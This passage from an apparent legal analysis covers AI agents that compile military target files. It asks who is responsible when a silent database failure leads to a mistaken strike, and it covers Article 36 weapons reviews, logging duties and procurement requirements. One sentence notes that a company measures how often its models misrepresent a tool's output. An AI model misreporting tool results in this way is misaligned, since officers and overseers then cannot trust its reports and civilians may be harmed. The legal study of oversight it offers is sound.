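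An example that Jensen borrows from Merel Ekelhof shows how little one person may verify even without AI. An F-16 pilot sets out to bomb a target that a team including a lawyer has already reviewed. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. Jensen concludes that responsibility for precautions is spread across many people, including those who develop, review and approve a weapon. This is a broad reading of "those who plan or decide", and it is also open to the objection that engineers do not plan attacks.

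The pilot in the example can rely on the briefing because somebody else was supposed to have verified the target. But if an agent compiled the file and everyone after it relied on the file, there may be no such person.

Jensen writes about autonomous weapons, not agents that prepare files for officers, but both views have consequences for monitoring. If the law requires human judgement, the pipeline has to give the officer the information needed to judge. An officer who cannot see that a search for nearby clinics failed has not judged whether there is one, however long the review lasts. The ICRC's requirement that the design enable judgement is therefore a good argument for showing dates, failed searches and conflicting records in the file.

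If a machine may perform the analysis, someone has to verify that it does so adequately. Jensen accepts that states may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot take the required precautions, and that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack when new evidence makes it unlawful. A system that treats an unresponsive database as proof that no clinic exists would fail that standard. Fault injection and logs would be among the few ways to discover this flaw before an attack, and they would matter more as fewer people checked the results.

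The views differ most when a pipeline performs very well in tests and an officer approves its files in 20 seconds. Under the ICRC's view, the force may still be breaking the law, because nobody made the required judgement. Under Jensen's view, the brief approval need not matter if the software did the analysis properly, but for the same reason, the officer's signature cannot make up for a faulty analysis.

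## Does a hidden error excuse the attacker?

A hidden error will usually protect the officer who approved the strike from a war crimes charge. It protects the state much less, because a state can breach its duty to take precautions even if none of its people meant any harm. In public debate after a mistaken strike, people often treat the officer's guilt and the state's breach as one question.

### Mistake of fact

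A mistake of fact is a false belief about the situation, such as the belief that a school is a barracks. It matters in criminal law because serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe these states of mind using the American Model Penal Code's categories. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't.

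Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Under its Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates the required state of mind. Hathaway and Khan conclude that the ICC could not convict an attacker who honestly believed the target was military, even if that belief was unreasonable. In the Lubanga case, ICC judges tried to read a form of recklessness into the statute, but the court's appeals judges rejected that reading.

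The Yugoslavia tribunal, by contrast, held in the Galić case that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The ICRC has taken the same view for decades. Hathaway and Khan argue that the ICC's stricter test reflects its role as a court of last resort for the gravest crimes, and so does not limit what other courts can punish under customary law.

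The idea that a court should judge commanders by the facts as they saw them is associated with Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary. Lawyers still disagree about whether such a mistake must also be reasonable. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* cites the English Morgan case, in which the court accepted an honest mistake even if it was unreasonable.

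The table applies these standards to an attack on a school.

| What the attacker knew | State of mind | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime if recklessness suffices? | Breach of the state's duty to take precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it was a school | Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That there was a serious, unjustifiable risk of its being civilian | Recklessness | No | Yes | Yes |
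| Nothing of a risk that a careful officer would have noticed | Negligence | No | No | Yes, if a feasible check was missing |
| Nothing, after every feasible check | Reasonable mistake | No | No | No |

Lawyers disagreed about whether the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 was a war crime. Pro-Russian separatists killed all 298 people on board, apparently believing that the aircraft was a Ukrainian military transport. According to Hathaway and Khan, the scholar Kevin Jon Heller considered it murder but not a war crime because the belief was honest. Another scholar, William Burke-White, thought it was probably a war crime because the attackers had not done everything feasible to verify the target. A Dutch court later convicted three men of murder.

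### Must a state's mistake also be reasonable?

The general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, do not require a guilty mind. A state is responsible if conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The answer therefore depends on what the particular obligation requires, as Pacholska (2022) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*.

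The duty to verify requires every feasible check, so an honest belief does not excuse a state that skipped one. The law professor Marko Milanovic, whom Hathaway and Khan discuss, concludes that an honest but unreasonable mistake always breaches this duty or a related one. An honest and reasonable mistake probably does not breach any duty.

The second conclusion is controversial because of the separate principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians. Some scholars read that rule objectively, so that a state that bombs a clinic has broken it, however careful the state was. They point out that the Protocol requires wilfulness for the grave breach of attacking civilians but does not mention it in the basic rule. Others argue that "directing" an attack against civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake negates.

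Pacholska finds modest support for reading the rule of distinction as requiring intent. In a later award, the commission that decided the Mekele case found no breach in Eritrea's shelling of civilian property, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea intended to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the UK High Court described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States also include intent in their official positions. Some scholars add that states often compensate victims of reasonable mistakes without admitting liability. Pacholska answers that states pay on the same terms for obvious violations, so the payments are weak evidence of what the law requires.

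When a failure is silent, it may matter more whose mistake has to be reasonable. The crew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade made an honest mistake, but Milanovic considers it probably unreasonable because many feasible precautions could have prevented it. The crew could not have updated the embassy databases or checked the method that produced the coordinates, so Milanovic's conclusion makes sense only if one judges the state as a whole, not just the last person in the chain.

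### A clean file and a failure nobody could see

Suppose a commander approves the strike on the drone workshop after reading "No protected sites within 300 metres". The database was down, so the search never ran. The software returned an empty list, and the pipeline kept no log. The bomb kills patients in a clinic on the ground floor.

The commander honestly believed that the site was military, which rules out a conviction under the Rome Statute. A conviction would also be unlikely under a recklessness standard, since nothing in the file pointed to a risk. But the commander may have known that some files are wrong. In the earlier invented example, about 4.8 of every 1,000 files wrongly marked a civilian site as military. If those errors are independent, a commander who approves 1,000 files can be 99.5% confident in each one and still be about 99% certain that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9952¹⁰⁰⁰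 ≈ 0.992).

This general knowledge can't be enough for a crime, or every large air campaign would be criminal. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable. The risk that remains after thorough checks may be justifiable, but the same risk is much harder to justify if the commander knows that searches fail silently and that a one-minute control query would expose the failure. A standard based on awareness also gives commanders a reason not to ask how their software fails. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating deliberate indifference as recklessness. Alex Whiting, a former prosecutor cited by Hathaway and Khan, describes the typical reckless commander as one who had time to reflect but did not care whether the targets were military or civilian.

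**The data officer** maintains the database and may know that it goes down every night. If the officer deliberately marked the clinic as military so that others would bomb it, the Rome Statute could apply, because it covers people who commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one. If the officer only neglected the database, a war crimes conviction is unlikely. Accomplice liability would not normally apply, because the commander committed no crime for the officer to assist.

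However, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) expects prosecutions to shift towards failures to act as people increasingly supervise systems instead of making each decision themselves. An officer who knew about the outages and told nobody would be an obvious candidate for such a prosecution. According to Bo, as of May 2025 no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

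**The contractor's** engineer wrote the connector, perhaps two years before the strike. Bo explains that such gaps in time and place make causation hard to establish, and that courts may ask what the developer could have foreseen. An error caused by an opaque AI model may be impossible to trace. An error caused by a connector that turns errors into empty lists is easier to trace, because an investigator can read the code. The engineer could still reply that the same connector worked well enough in a supply office. That defence would be much weaker if the company had discovered the danger in its own tests and kept quiet.

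The state is responsible for the conduct of its officers and officials, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for private contractors who act under its instructions, direction or control. A company that only sold it software might fall outside that rule, but the state itself decided to use the software for targeting.

The state could rely on an example from Pacholska. Villagers carrying machetes flee towards a military base at night, a weapon system and human sentries both wrongly identify them as attackers, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska finds no breach and considers it legally irrelevant whether the wrong information came from AI or from people. But the example assumes that no further precaution was feasible, which is in dispute when a state could have built a pipeline that reports failed searches.

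The state could also call the failed search a technical malfunction. Pacholska notes that harm from technical errors has traditionally not counted as a breach, and asks whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a technical error or a mistake of fact. She warns against treating every AI malfunction as a technical error. A purely mechanical malfunction may qualify as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control, but a state cannot plead it if its own conduct caused the situation, and the connector in this case worked as designed.

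On balance, the commander should not be convicted, but the state should probably still be held responsible if making failed searches visible was feasible. The conclusion about the state depends on either the broad reading of the duty to verify or the duty of constant care. On the narrow reading, a state whose officers did all they could that night may not have breached any obligation.

In practice, blame may still fall on the commander. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that people continued to hold the pilot responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo also mentions the "forced error", a human mistake that earlier parts of the system made inevitable, which describes the commander's position well.

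### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. No AI agent was involved. According to US Central Command's April 2016 summary, the crew had taken off early without the no-strike data. Electronic systems then failed in flight, so the crew could not receive updates. When the intended target's coordinates led them to an open field, the crew chose a nearby building that seemed to match a verbal description.

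Shortly before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's. Software could have made that comparison almost instantly. The crew did know about the loss of communications and carried on, so that was not a silent failure.

The military investigation attributed the attack to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and found that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Hathaway and Khan report that 16 service members received administrative punishments and none faced criminal charges. According to the published summary, the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. But Pacholska cites the investigation as an example of treating a failure to take feasible precautions as a violation of humanitarian law. The attack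 was therefore unlawful, even though nobody was criminally liable for it.

Critics focused on the standard of intent. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* objects that the investigation cited no authority for distinguishing "human errors" from a violation of the law of war. Human Rights Watch's John Sifton called the lack of charges "inexplicable" and pointed to earlier prosecutions for recklessness or negligence, including under American military law. The law professor Jens Ohlin worried that if intent included recklessness, every strike with foreseeable but lawful civilian deaths would become a crime, so he proposed a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan do not share this worry because they regard expected harm from a lawful strike as a separate issue.

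### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran took a stricter view of the strike on the school in Minab. In its report of 17 September 2026, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission also noted that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed the results of its own investigation.

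The finding rests on recklessness. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, says the investigators found that US forces had acted recklessly before the strike, and Rona describes the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, says the mission also concluded that the missiles were meant for the school building and had not simply missed the neighbouring base. That conclusion is compatible with recklessness, because an attacker can deliberately aim at a building while wrongly believing that it is military.

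If a war crime requires intent, the public evidence falls well short of proving one, because nobody has shown that the planners knew the building was a school. Recklessness is easier to argue if senior commanders did bypass the warnings about old intelligence. But those warnings were general, so a prosecutor would have to show that the risk for each unchecked target was substantial and unjustifiable. Planners who never saw the warnings might be negligent at most, though the state could still be in breach. The easiest claim to support is Amnesty International's (2026) that US forces failed to take feasible precautions.

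A person can criticise the finding without defending the strike. The writer in Opinio Juris calls the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing but has "no doubt" that the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the conflict.

Rona's criticism that the mission could have said more seems justified on two points. First, the word "indiscriminate" covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. If planners chose this building because they believed it was military, the strike could be described instead as a mistaken attack on a civilian object. The word fits better if they did not care whether the building's label was still accurate. Second, Article 85 of the Protocol makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm, so the mission needed another legal basis, presumably customary law, for a crime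 of recklessness.

The finding also attributes the crime to the United States. Hathaway and Khan quote the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that such crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". Convicting a particular person would require evidence about what that person knew, which a finding about a state cannot replace.

Lawyers were still working on accountability in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, considered it under humanitarian law. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the question because photographs can show that a building was a school, but usually not what was in the target file or which warnings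 the commander saw, and the attacker holds that evidence.

### Does a duty to investigate require records?

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and try people accused of grave breaches, and to suppress other violations. Hathaway and Khan infer that a state must investigate when it learns of a possible violation. Article 87 of the Protocol also requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities. None of these provisions expressly requires a force to record how its software assembled a target file.

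The duty to investigate arguably implies such a requirement. Without a log, investigators of the clinic bombing may be unable to tell whether the search failed or the database had no entry for the clinic. A state could then investigate every mistaken strike without learning its cause. Hathaway and Khan also argue that states have a legal obligation to correct systems that cause repeated mistakes. A state can hardly meet that obligation if it cannot tell when a mistake has been repeated. In a footnote, Hathaway and Khan leave open whether the obligation extends to finding and fixing errors in AI systems.

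Their research shows how useful records can be. Khan sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, totaling over 5,600 pages. The two could then look for recurring failures that no single case would reveal. The weaknesses they list in the military's investigations include incomplete or inaccurate strike logs and units that investigated themselves.

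The main counter-argument is that states write record-keeping duties explicitly when they want them. The protocol on mines requires forces to record where they lay mines, and the Third Geneva Convention requires information bureaus for prisoners of war. The lack of a similar duty for targeting records could therefore be deliberate. It could also simply be that deminers and prisoners' families need those other records, whereas the drafters of the 1970s had no reason to think about failed database queries.

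Secrecy is another objection to keeping logs, but it is a better reason to restrict who can read a log than to have no log at all, because a state can give its own investigators security clearance. Secrecy does make a log less useful to outsiders, and the UN mission would have gained nothing from even a perfect record if the Pentagon had refused to share it.

The implied duty is most convincing in a modest form. A force that knows its pipeline can fail without anyone noticing should keep enough information to find out whether it did, and should not delete that information after a strike. A duty to store every query and every version of the software for years is much harder to derive from the treaties.

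Even a good log would settle only some of the questions. It could show that the search timed out, that the file nevertheless contained the statement "No protected sites within 300 metres", and that the officer received no alert. This would support the officer's claim of an honest mistake and direct the investigation towards whoever configured the software. A record that an alert about the failed search was dismissed from the officer's account would be evidence of recklessness, but it could not prove that the officer had read or understood the alert, or even that the officer was using the account. The log also could not show whether another check was feasible that night.

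A state that keeps logs may therefore be creating evidence against itself. The Mekele award gives states some incentive to keep them anyway, because the commission counted Eritrea's withholding of evidence against it. But a state risks such an inference only if a tribunal can hear the case, and Pacholska describes that commission's power to rule on state responsibility for violations of humanitarian law as "exceedingly rare".

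## Can a weapons review demand monitoring of an AI pipeline?

A state that fears what its logs might reveal will probably not keep them unless something obliges it to. Article 36 of Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare for legality, might create that obligation before a strike goes wrong. Unlike most of humanitarian law, it also applies in peacetime, which helps because the argument from constant care is weakest for a software contract signed then. But lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only handles data, and about how much a reviewer may demand if it does.

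### What Article 36 requires

The duty arises when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the state must keep the weapon off the battlefield if every use would be unlawful, and that if only some uses would be, it must restrict those uses.

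The duty to review begins when a state starts studying a system, though Buchan expects only a light check at that point and a fuller one during development. A state that buys the system has to conduct its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another state. A last check before the system enters service can be brief if the earlier ones were thorough.

The treaty does not specify who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official would be enough, and Buchan thinks even a commander in the field could conduct the review with a legal adviser. That would rarely work well for AI. The reviewer has to understand how developers trained and tested the system and check it against every body of law that applies, including human rights law.

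Few states have publicly described their review procedures. SIPRI (2017) used a questionnaire to compile those of nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. According to a 2019 estimate cited by Buchan, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, although about 175 states are parties to the Protocol.

The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but both conduct weapons reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews without calling them a duty. The ICRC also derives a duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which bind both countries and require them to ensure respect for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks the resulting duty is narrower, requiring a review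 only before a weapon enters service and only for compliance with humanitarian law.

### Is an agent that compiles target files a "means of warfare"?

An agent that reads three databases and fills in a target file does not itself injure anyone. Article 36 therefore covers it only if it is part of a weapon or counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. The Protocol does not define any of these terms.

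Many lawyers use the definition of a means of warfare that Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, proposed in 2003. It covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Buchan applies this definition to Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets. Buchan considers all three means of warfare because they help people identify whom or what to attack, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not count.

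Maps are hard to separate from the rest of a targeting pipeline. A town map becomes part of the targeting process once an agent searches it for clinics near a workshop. Inaccurate maps contributed to the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

In 2022 Klonowska, a researcher with a project on military AI at the Asser Institute, proposed four criteria for reviewing technology that is not a weapon. A reviewer would ask whether its use risks breaching international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it gives decision-makers processed information they can act on, and whether the force intends to use it in hostilities. A plain video feed would not meet the third criterion, but software that recognises targets in the video would, and so would an agent that shortens an analyst's note to "light industrial building". According to Buchan, Klonowska had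 concluded in 2020 that decision support systems are at least methods of warfare and need a review. But Klonowska calls for a shift in how lawyers think about weapons, so the criteria are partly a proposal for what states should do.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, reach the opposite conclusion about a fictional system that recommends strikes to a commander. They count only weapons, and whatever a weapon needs to work as intended, as means of attack. They define a method of attack as a way of delivering a physical effect, such as aerial bombardment. In their view, software that informs a commander's decision is neither, and the same is true of a computer used to prepare slides for a targeting meeting. They would make an exception if other assets struck the system's targets without any further decision.

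The weak point in this argument is that Sari and Evans develop their definitions for Article 57, which refers to means and methods of attack, and then apply them to Article 36, which refers to the broader category of means and methods of warfare. For example, the Protocol treats starving civilians as a method of warfare, and a besieging army can do that without launching an attack. Sari and Evans's caution is still understandable, because almost everything an army buys helps it fight. If any contribution to a targeting decision were enough to require review, a state might have to review even its email system.

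Their exception also produces an odd result when officers review an agent's files carelessly. If they approve each file after 20 seconds, a human decision still comes between the file and the strike, so the software stays outside Article 36, although its errors are more dangerous than they would be with careful officers.

Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC takes a broad view, treating decision support as a means of warfare when it is built into a weapons platform and as a method when it influences how a force uses its weapons. They add that states have not yet addressed the question systematically, and the national positions that Buchan, Klonowska and others quote support this. The last column of the table is inferred from the wording of those positions, except for the United Kingdom.

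| State | Published position | Does it cover an agent that compiles target files? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reviews only weapons and weapon systems; a 1979 army regulation limits these to components that directly injure or damage | Probably not |
| Denmark | Reviews weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems | Probably not |
| Netherlands and Switzerland | Include a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system; said in 2017 that the scope of "means" was open to debate | Unclear |
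| United Kingdom | Reviews weapons, means and methods | Perhaps not, according to Sari and Evans |
| Australia | Reviews new or materially modified weapons, means and methods before they enter service | Only if it counts as a means or method |

The American position has the largest practical effect because of Maven. If only weapons and weapon systems need a review, Maven could have grown from a video-analysis tool into a targeting platform without needing one.

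The broad view fits the word "warfare" better, at least for software that nominates targets or assembles evidence about them, but too few states have endorsed it for it to be settled law. States can still review such software voluntarily.

### An imagined review

Suppose a state does so, and a supplier offers it an agent that merges an imagery archive, a land registry and a database of protected sites into files like the one on the drone workshop.

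A conventional review would probably find nothing wrong with the pipeline. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes the usual steps. The reviewer decides whether the item needs a review, looks for a specific ban, considers the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and then applies national policy. No treaty bans database agents, and the agents do not themselves injure anyone. The danger is that their use will lead to breaches of the rules on distinction and precautions, which reviewers normally leave to the commanders who use the weapon.

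Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" for autonomous weapons to assess whether the software can perform a targeting task while complying with the rules for that task. The method also applies fairly well to an agent that compiles files, because the agent performs part of the verification even though it is not an autonomous weapon.

The reviewer would start with the intended use. An agent with several days to document a building can repeat a failed search, while one with ten minutes to document a vehicle may not be able to. The reviewer would then identify the relevant rule, here the duty to verify, and decide how well the agent must perform. Sari and Evans point out that nobody has settled whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

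Next, the reviewer would ask the supplier for evidence, such as a list of data sources, the error code each one returns when it fails, past test results and a sample log. Buchan worries that good test results may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain how a neural network produced them. That worry is fair for the agent's language model but applies less to the connectors around it, because an engineer can read their code and check whether a failed search looks different from an empty one.

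The reviewer would also want fault tests under varied conditions, since Copeland notes that a system may perform a task lawfully in one situation and not in another. Buchan gives the example of an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed in bad weather. For the agent, a comparable adverse condition is a database outage. In an invented example, testers disable the protected-sites database in 200 runs. The agent reports the outage in 98 of the 100 runs where the connector returns an error code, but in only five of the 100 where it returns an empty list.

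These results need not lead to a rejection. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews, which Buchan quotes, advises reviewers to attach conditions to an approval and build them into rules of engagement or operating procedures. Australia's guide similarly allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful but subject to "employment considerations". One sensible condition would prohibit relying on the agent to find protected sites while the database is down.

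Officers can follow that condition only if they know that the database is down. This is where Article 36 comes closest to requiring monitoring. If a state must identify when using a system would be unlawful, and one such case is a failure that nobody can see, a written restriction cannot work without an alert or a program that blocks the file.

The state could instead meet its obligation by having the reviewer forbid officers to rely on the agent's searches and require a separate search for every target. No log would then be necessary, though the agent would save much less time. A review can recommend against using a mortar close to civilians, even though the legality of firing one depends on where soldiers fire it. A review can therefore also address software with poor error messages, even if the state objects that the Protocol prohibits attacks without proper verification, not the software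 itself.

### When does an update make the agent "new"?

The approval would also have to specify which changes require another review, because Article 36 covers only "new" systems. Buchan treats an existing system as new after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel is not material, but allowing defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks is. A change in the state's legal obligations also requires a new review. British policy is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover their whole lifecycle, which Buchan thinks the treaty does not require.

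Replacing the agent's language model is harder to classify. Civilian tests have found large differences between models in how they handle false data, but the supplier may regard the replacement as maintenance. Suppose the supplier updates the model every two weeks and a full review takes ten working days (both figures are invented). Reviewing all 26 updates a year would take 260 working days, more than most people work in a year. If the force ran an automatic fault test after each update and only three updates performed worse than before, full reviews of those three would take 30 working days. Without such a test, the state may not know whether a change was material, and so whether it must conduct another review.

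This argument does not extend to changes in the data. If the land registry stops updating its records, the agent's software stays the same, so on Buchan's reading nothing is new. Copeland would cover such cases with a "governance stage", in which the state monitors whether an autonomous weapon remains lawful while in service.

The reviewer's demands therefore have quite different foundations.

| Demand | Main basis |
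|---|---|
| A description of the intended use | Treaty text: the state must assess the system's employment |
| The state's own review, whatever the supplier claims | Treaty text: the duty falls on the state |
| Technical data and earlier test results | Scholars' proposals and ICRC guidance |
| Fault tests in realistic scenarios | Scholars' proposals; Australian policy includes a trial of functional reviews |
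| Limits on use where use would be unlawful | Treaty text, as Buchan and the ICRC read it |
| Conditions attached to the approval | National policy in Australia, and ICRC guidance |
| An alert when a search fails | An inference from the limits on use |
| Another review after a material change | Treaty text ("new"), as Buchan reads it; British and Australian policy |
| Monitoring throughout the system's service | Scholars' proposals; Australian policy plans lifecycle reviews for autonomous weapons |

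### Normal use, secrecy and staff

A review covers a system's normal or expected use, not misuse, and it cannot assess each attack in advance. Databases regularly go down for maintenance, so a state could not convincingly argue that an outage is abnormal and therefore outside the reviewer's task. Sari and Evans argue more generally that operators must address the foreseeable limitations of AI systems. A reviewer can't know whether the map of a particular town will be accurate on the morning of a strike two years later, and can at most require an age limit for map data and a way to enforce it.

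States usually keep their reviews secret, so a parliament or a court may never learn whether anyone asked about failed searches. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and reporting. States could partly do this by publishing their reviewers' questions but not the answers. An enemy would gain little from knowing that a reviewer asks whether a failed search looks different from one that found nothing.

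Reviewers are also in short supply. The British team that conducts Article 36 reviews is made up of experienced military lawyers, but Sari and Evans describe its capacity as limited and already stretched. The team deals with the Ministry of Defence's existing suppliers and has no mandate to advise the start-ups that most need guidance.

### What a defence ministry should tell its suppliers

A start-up may have finished its product before a formal review begins. In Britain, the first review takes place when the ministry commits money to developing a capability. This timing suits fighter aircraft better than software written with private investment. Anduril, an American defence company, advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". If a reviewer discovers that a finished product cannot record failed searches, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, restrict the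 product's use or accept the legal risk.

Sari and Evans want the ministry to tell companies much earlier what the law requires. In its directive on AI, the ministry devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and tells developers to get their own legal advice. Many developers are small firms without a lawyer, and even a firm with good lawyers cannot decide how Britain interprets its legal obligations. Sari and Evans therefore ask the ministry to treat law and ethics separately, work out what the law requires for each use of AI, and turn the answer into performance requirements.

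Sari and Evans use a fictional case that comes close to a silent failure. The ministry's own researchers wrote it as an exercise in AI ethics. A commander orders an urgent strike on the advice of an AI system that has flawed data or analysis about where civilians are and does not flag its uncertainty. Sari and Evans conclude that designers must give operators whatever information they need to reassure themselves that the system is working lawfully. If a force relies on a system to verify targets by itself, operators must also monitor whether the system keeps performing well enough.

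Sari and Evans exclude this kind of software from Article 36 but still derive a demand for monitoring from the duty to verify. If supporters of monitoring lost the argument about "means of warfare", they would lose a compulsory check before purchase, but they would still have a legal argument for monitoring the software in use.

A ministry must also be able to check what suppliers tell it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, found that the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Palantir, Anduril, Helsing and Anthropic hardly mention humanitarian law. They recommend independent tests, by the state or a trusted third party, and contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose legally relevant information. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that states write "explicit, testable and contractable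 requirements" before inviting bids. A requirement that every failed search return a different code from the one for an empty result would meet that standard, since a tester could check it in an afternoon, whereas "the system must be reliable" would not. They also want states to publish their expectations on matters such as error rates, documentation and test methods.

For an agent, the contract would also have to give the force notice of model updates, a fixed version to test, and permission to disable data sources and observe the effects. An existing Australian Department of Defence instruction could help with the notice. It requires staff to involve the department's lawyers in the development or acquisition of new or materially modified weapons, means and methods of warfare, and it also applies to contractors whose contracts include the requirement.

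### What model evaluations leave out

In November 2025, Britain began piloting an "AI Model Arena" that evaluates suppliers' models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This should help buyers compare models. But a model could score well and still produce false target files in a pipeline whose connector hides outages, unless the benchmarks include the connector.

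In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Dorsey and Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover humanitarian law or military decision support. Companies mostly test models in static conditions to compare them with competitors. Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to instead test the model together with its data and interfaces, the people who use it, the command structure and the speed of work.

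Companies' tests are somewhat relevant to targeting. For example, Anthropic measures how often its models misrepresent a tool's output, which is one way a silent failure can begin. But this measure cannot show whether an officer in a hurry would notice the failure.

A test in which analysts have an hour for each file would reveal little about their performance at the pace of the Iran war. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. They also cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise, so a check that used to take 100 minutes would take three. The figure doesn't measure how many errors people missed in those three minutes. The staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from about 40 to nine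 during 2025, which left fewer people to check for missed errors.

Shoker and Dorsey conclude that states should have to prove, before deployment, that such systems can operate within the law. Where Article 36 applies, it already requires the state to reach a view on this before the system enters service, but it sets no standard of proof and does not oblige the state to show its evidence to anyone. Shoker and Dorsey do not propose a figure either, so "proof" could mean anything from a passed benchmark to a measured limit on the rate of missed faults.

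### Public signs of a logging requirement

Some state may already have approved a targeting system on condition that it logs its errors, but reviews are secret, so the public would not know. The Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI strategy is a public plan for something similar. According to Goussac and Boulanin, it called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when the military cannot use a product in line with its own ethical principles.

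A plan for contract language is much weaker than a signed contract, and "performance monitoring" could mean measuring how often the software is available without recording failed searches. Goussac and Boulanin add that it is still unclear how the Pentagon can apply this guidance while shortening its procurement timelines. Australia's plan to review autonomous weapons throughout their lifecycle is closer to continuous monitoring, but it covers weapons, not the software that prepares target files. Neither plan makes error reporting a condition for approving a targeting pipeline. If states published their expectations of suppliers, as Goussac and Boulanin recommend, outsiders could at least see whether they include error reporting, even if the reviews stayed secret.

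## What have states said and done?

No treaty on targeting mentions software logs or failed database searches, so anyone who argues that states must monitor their targeting pipelines has to rely on general duties such as those in Article 57. The behaviour of states can make these duties more specific.

What states say and do can create customary law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states that a rule particularly affects. It also required evidence that states acted because they believed the law obliged them to, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The court noted that states observe many diplomatic ceremonies almost without exception, but out of courtesy or tradition, so the ceremonies create no law.

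Other states must also know about the practice. In its 2018 commentary on custom, the UN's International Law Commission found it hard to see how confidential conduct could help form a rule before somebody reveals it. A force that records every failed search in a classified system may be very careful, but its conduct adds nothing to custom while those records stay secret.

Practice can also affect how lawyers interpret a treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter of Protocol I must take account of later practice that establishes that the parties agree on its meaning. The United States never joined the Protocol, so its changes to Maven can contribute to custom but can't show what the parties think Article 57 means.

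The table therefore separates the international rules that bind each state from its own policy, what its officials say in public, and what its forces reportedly do.

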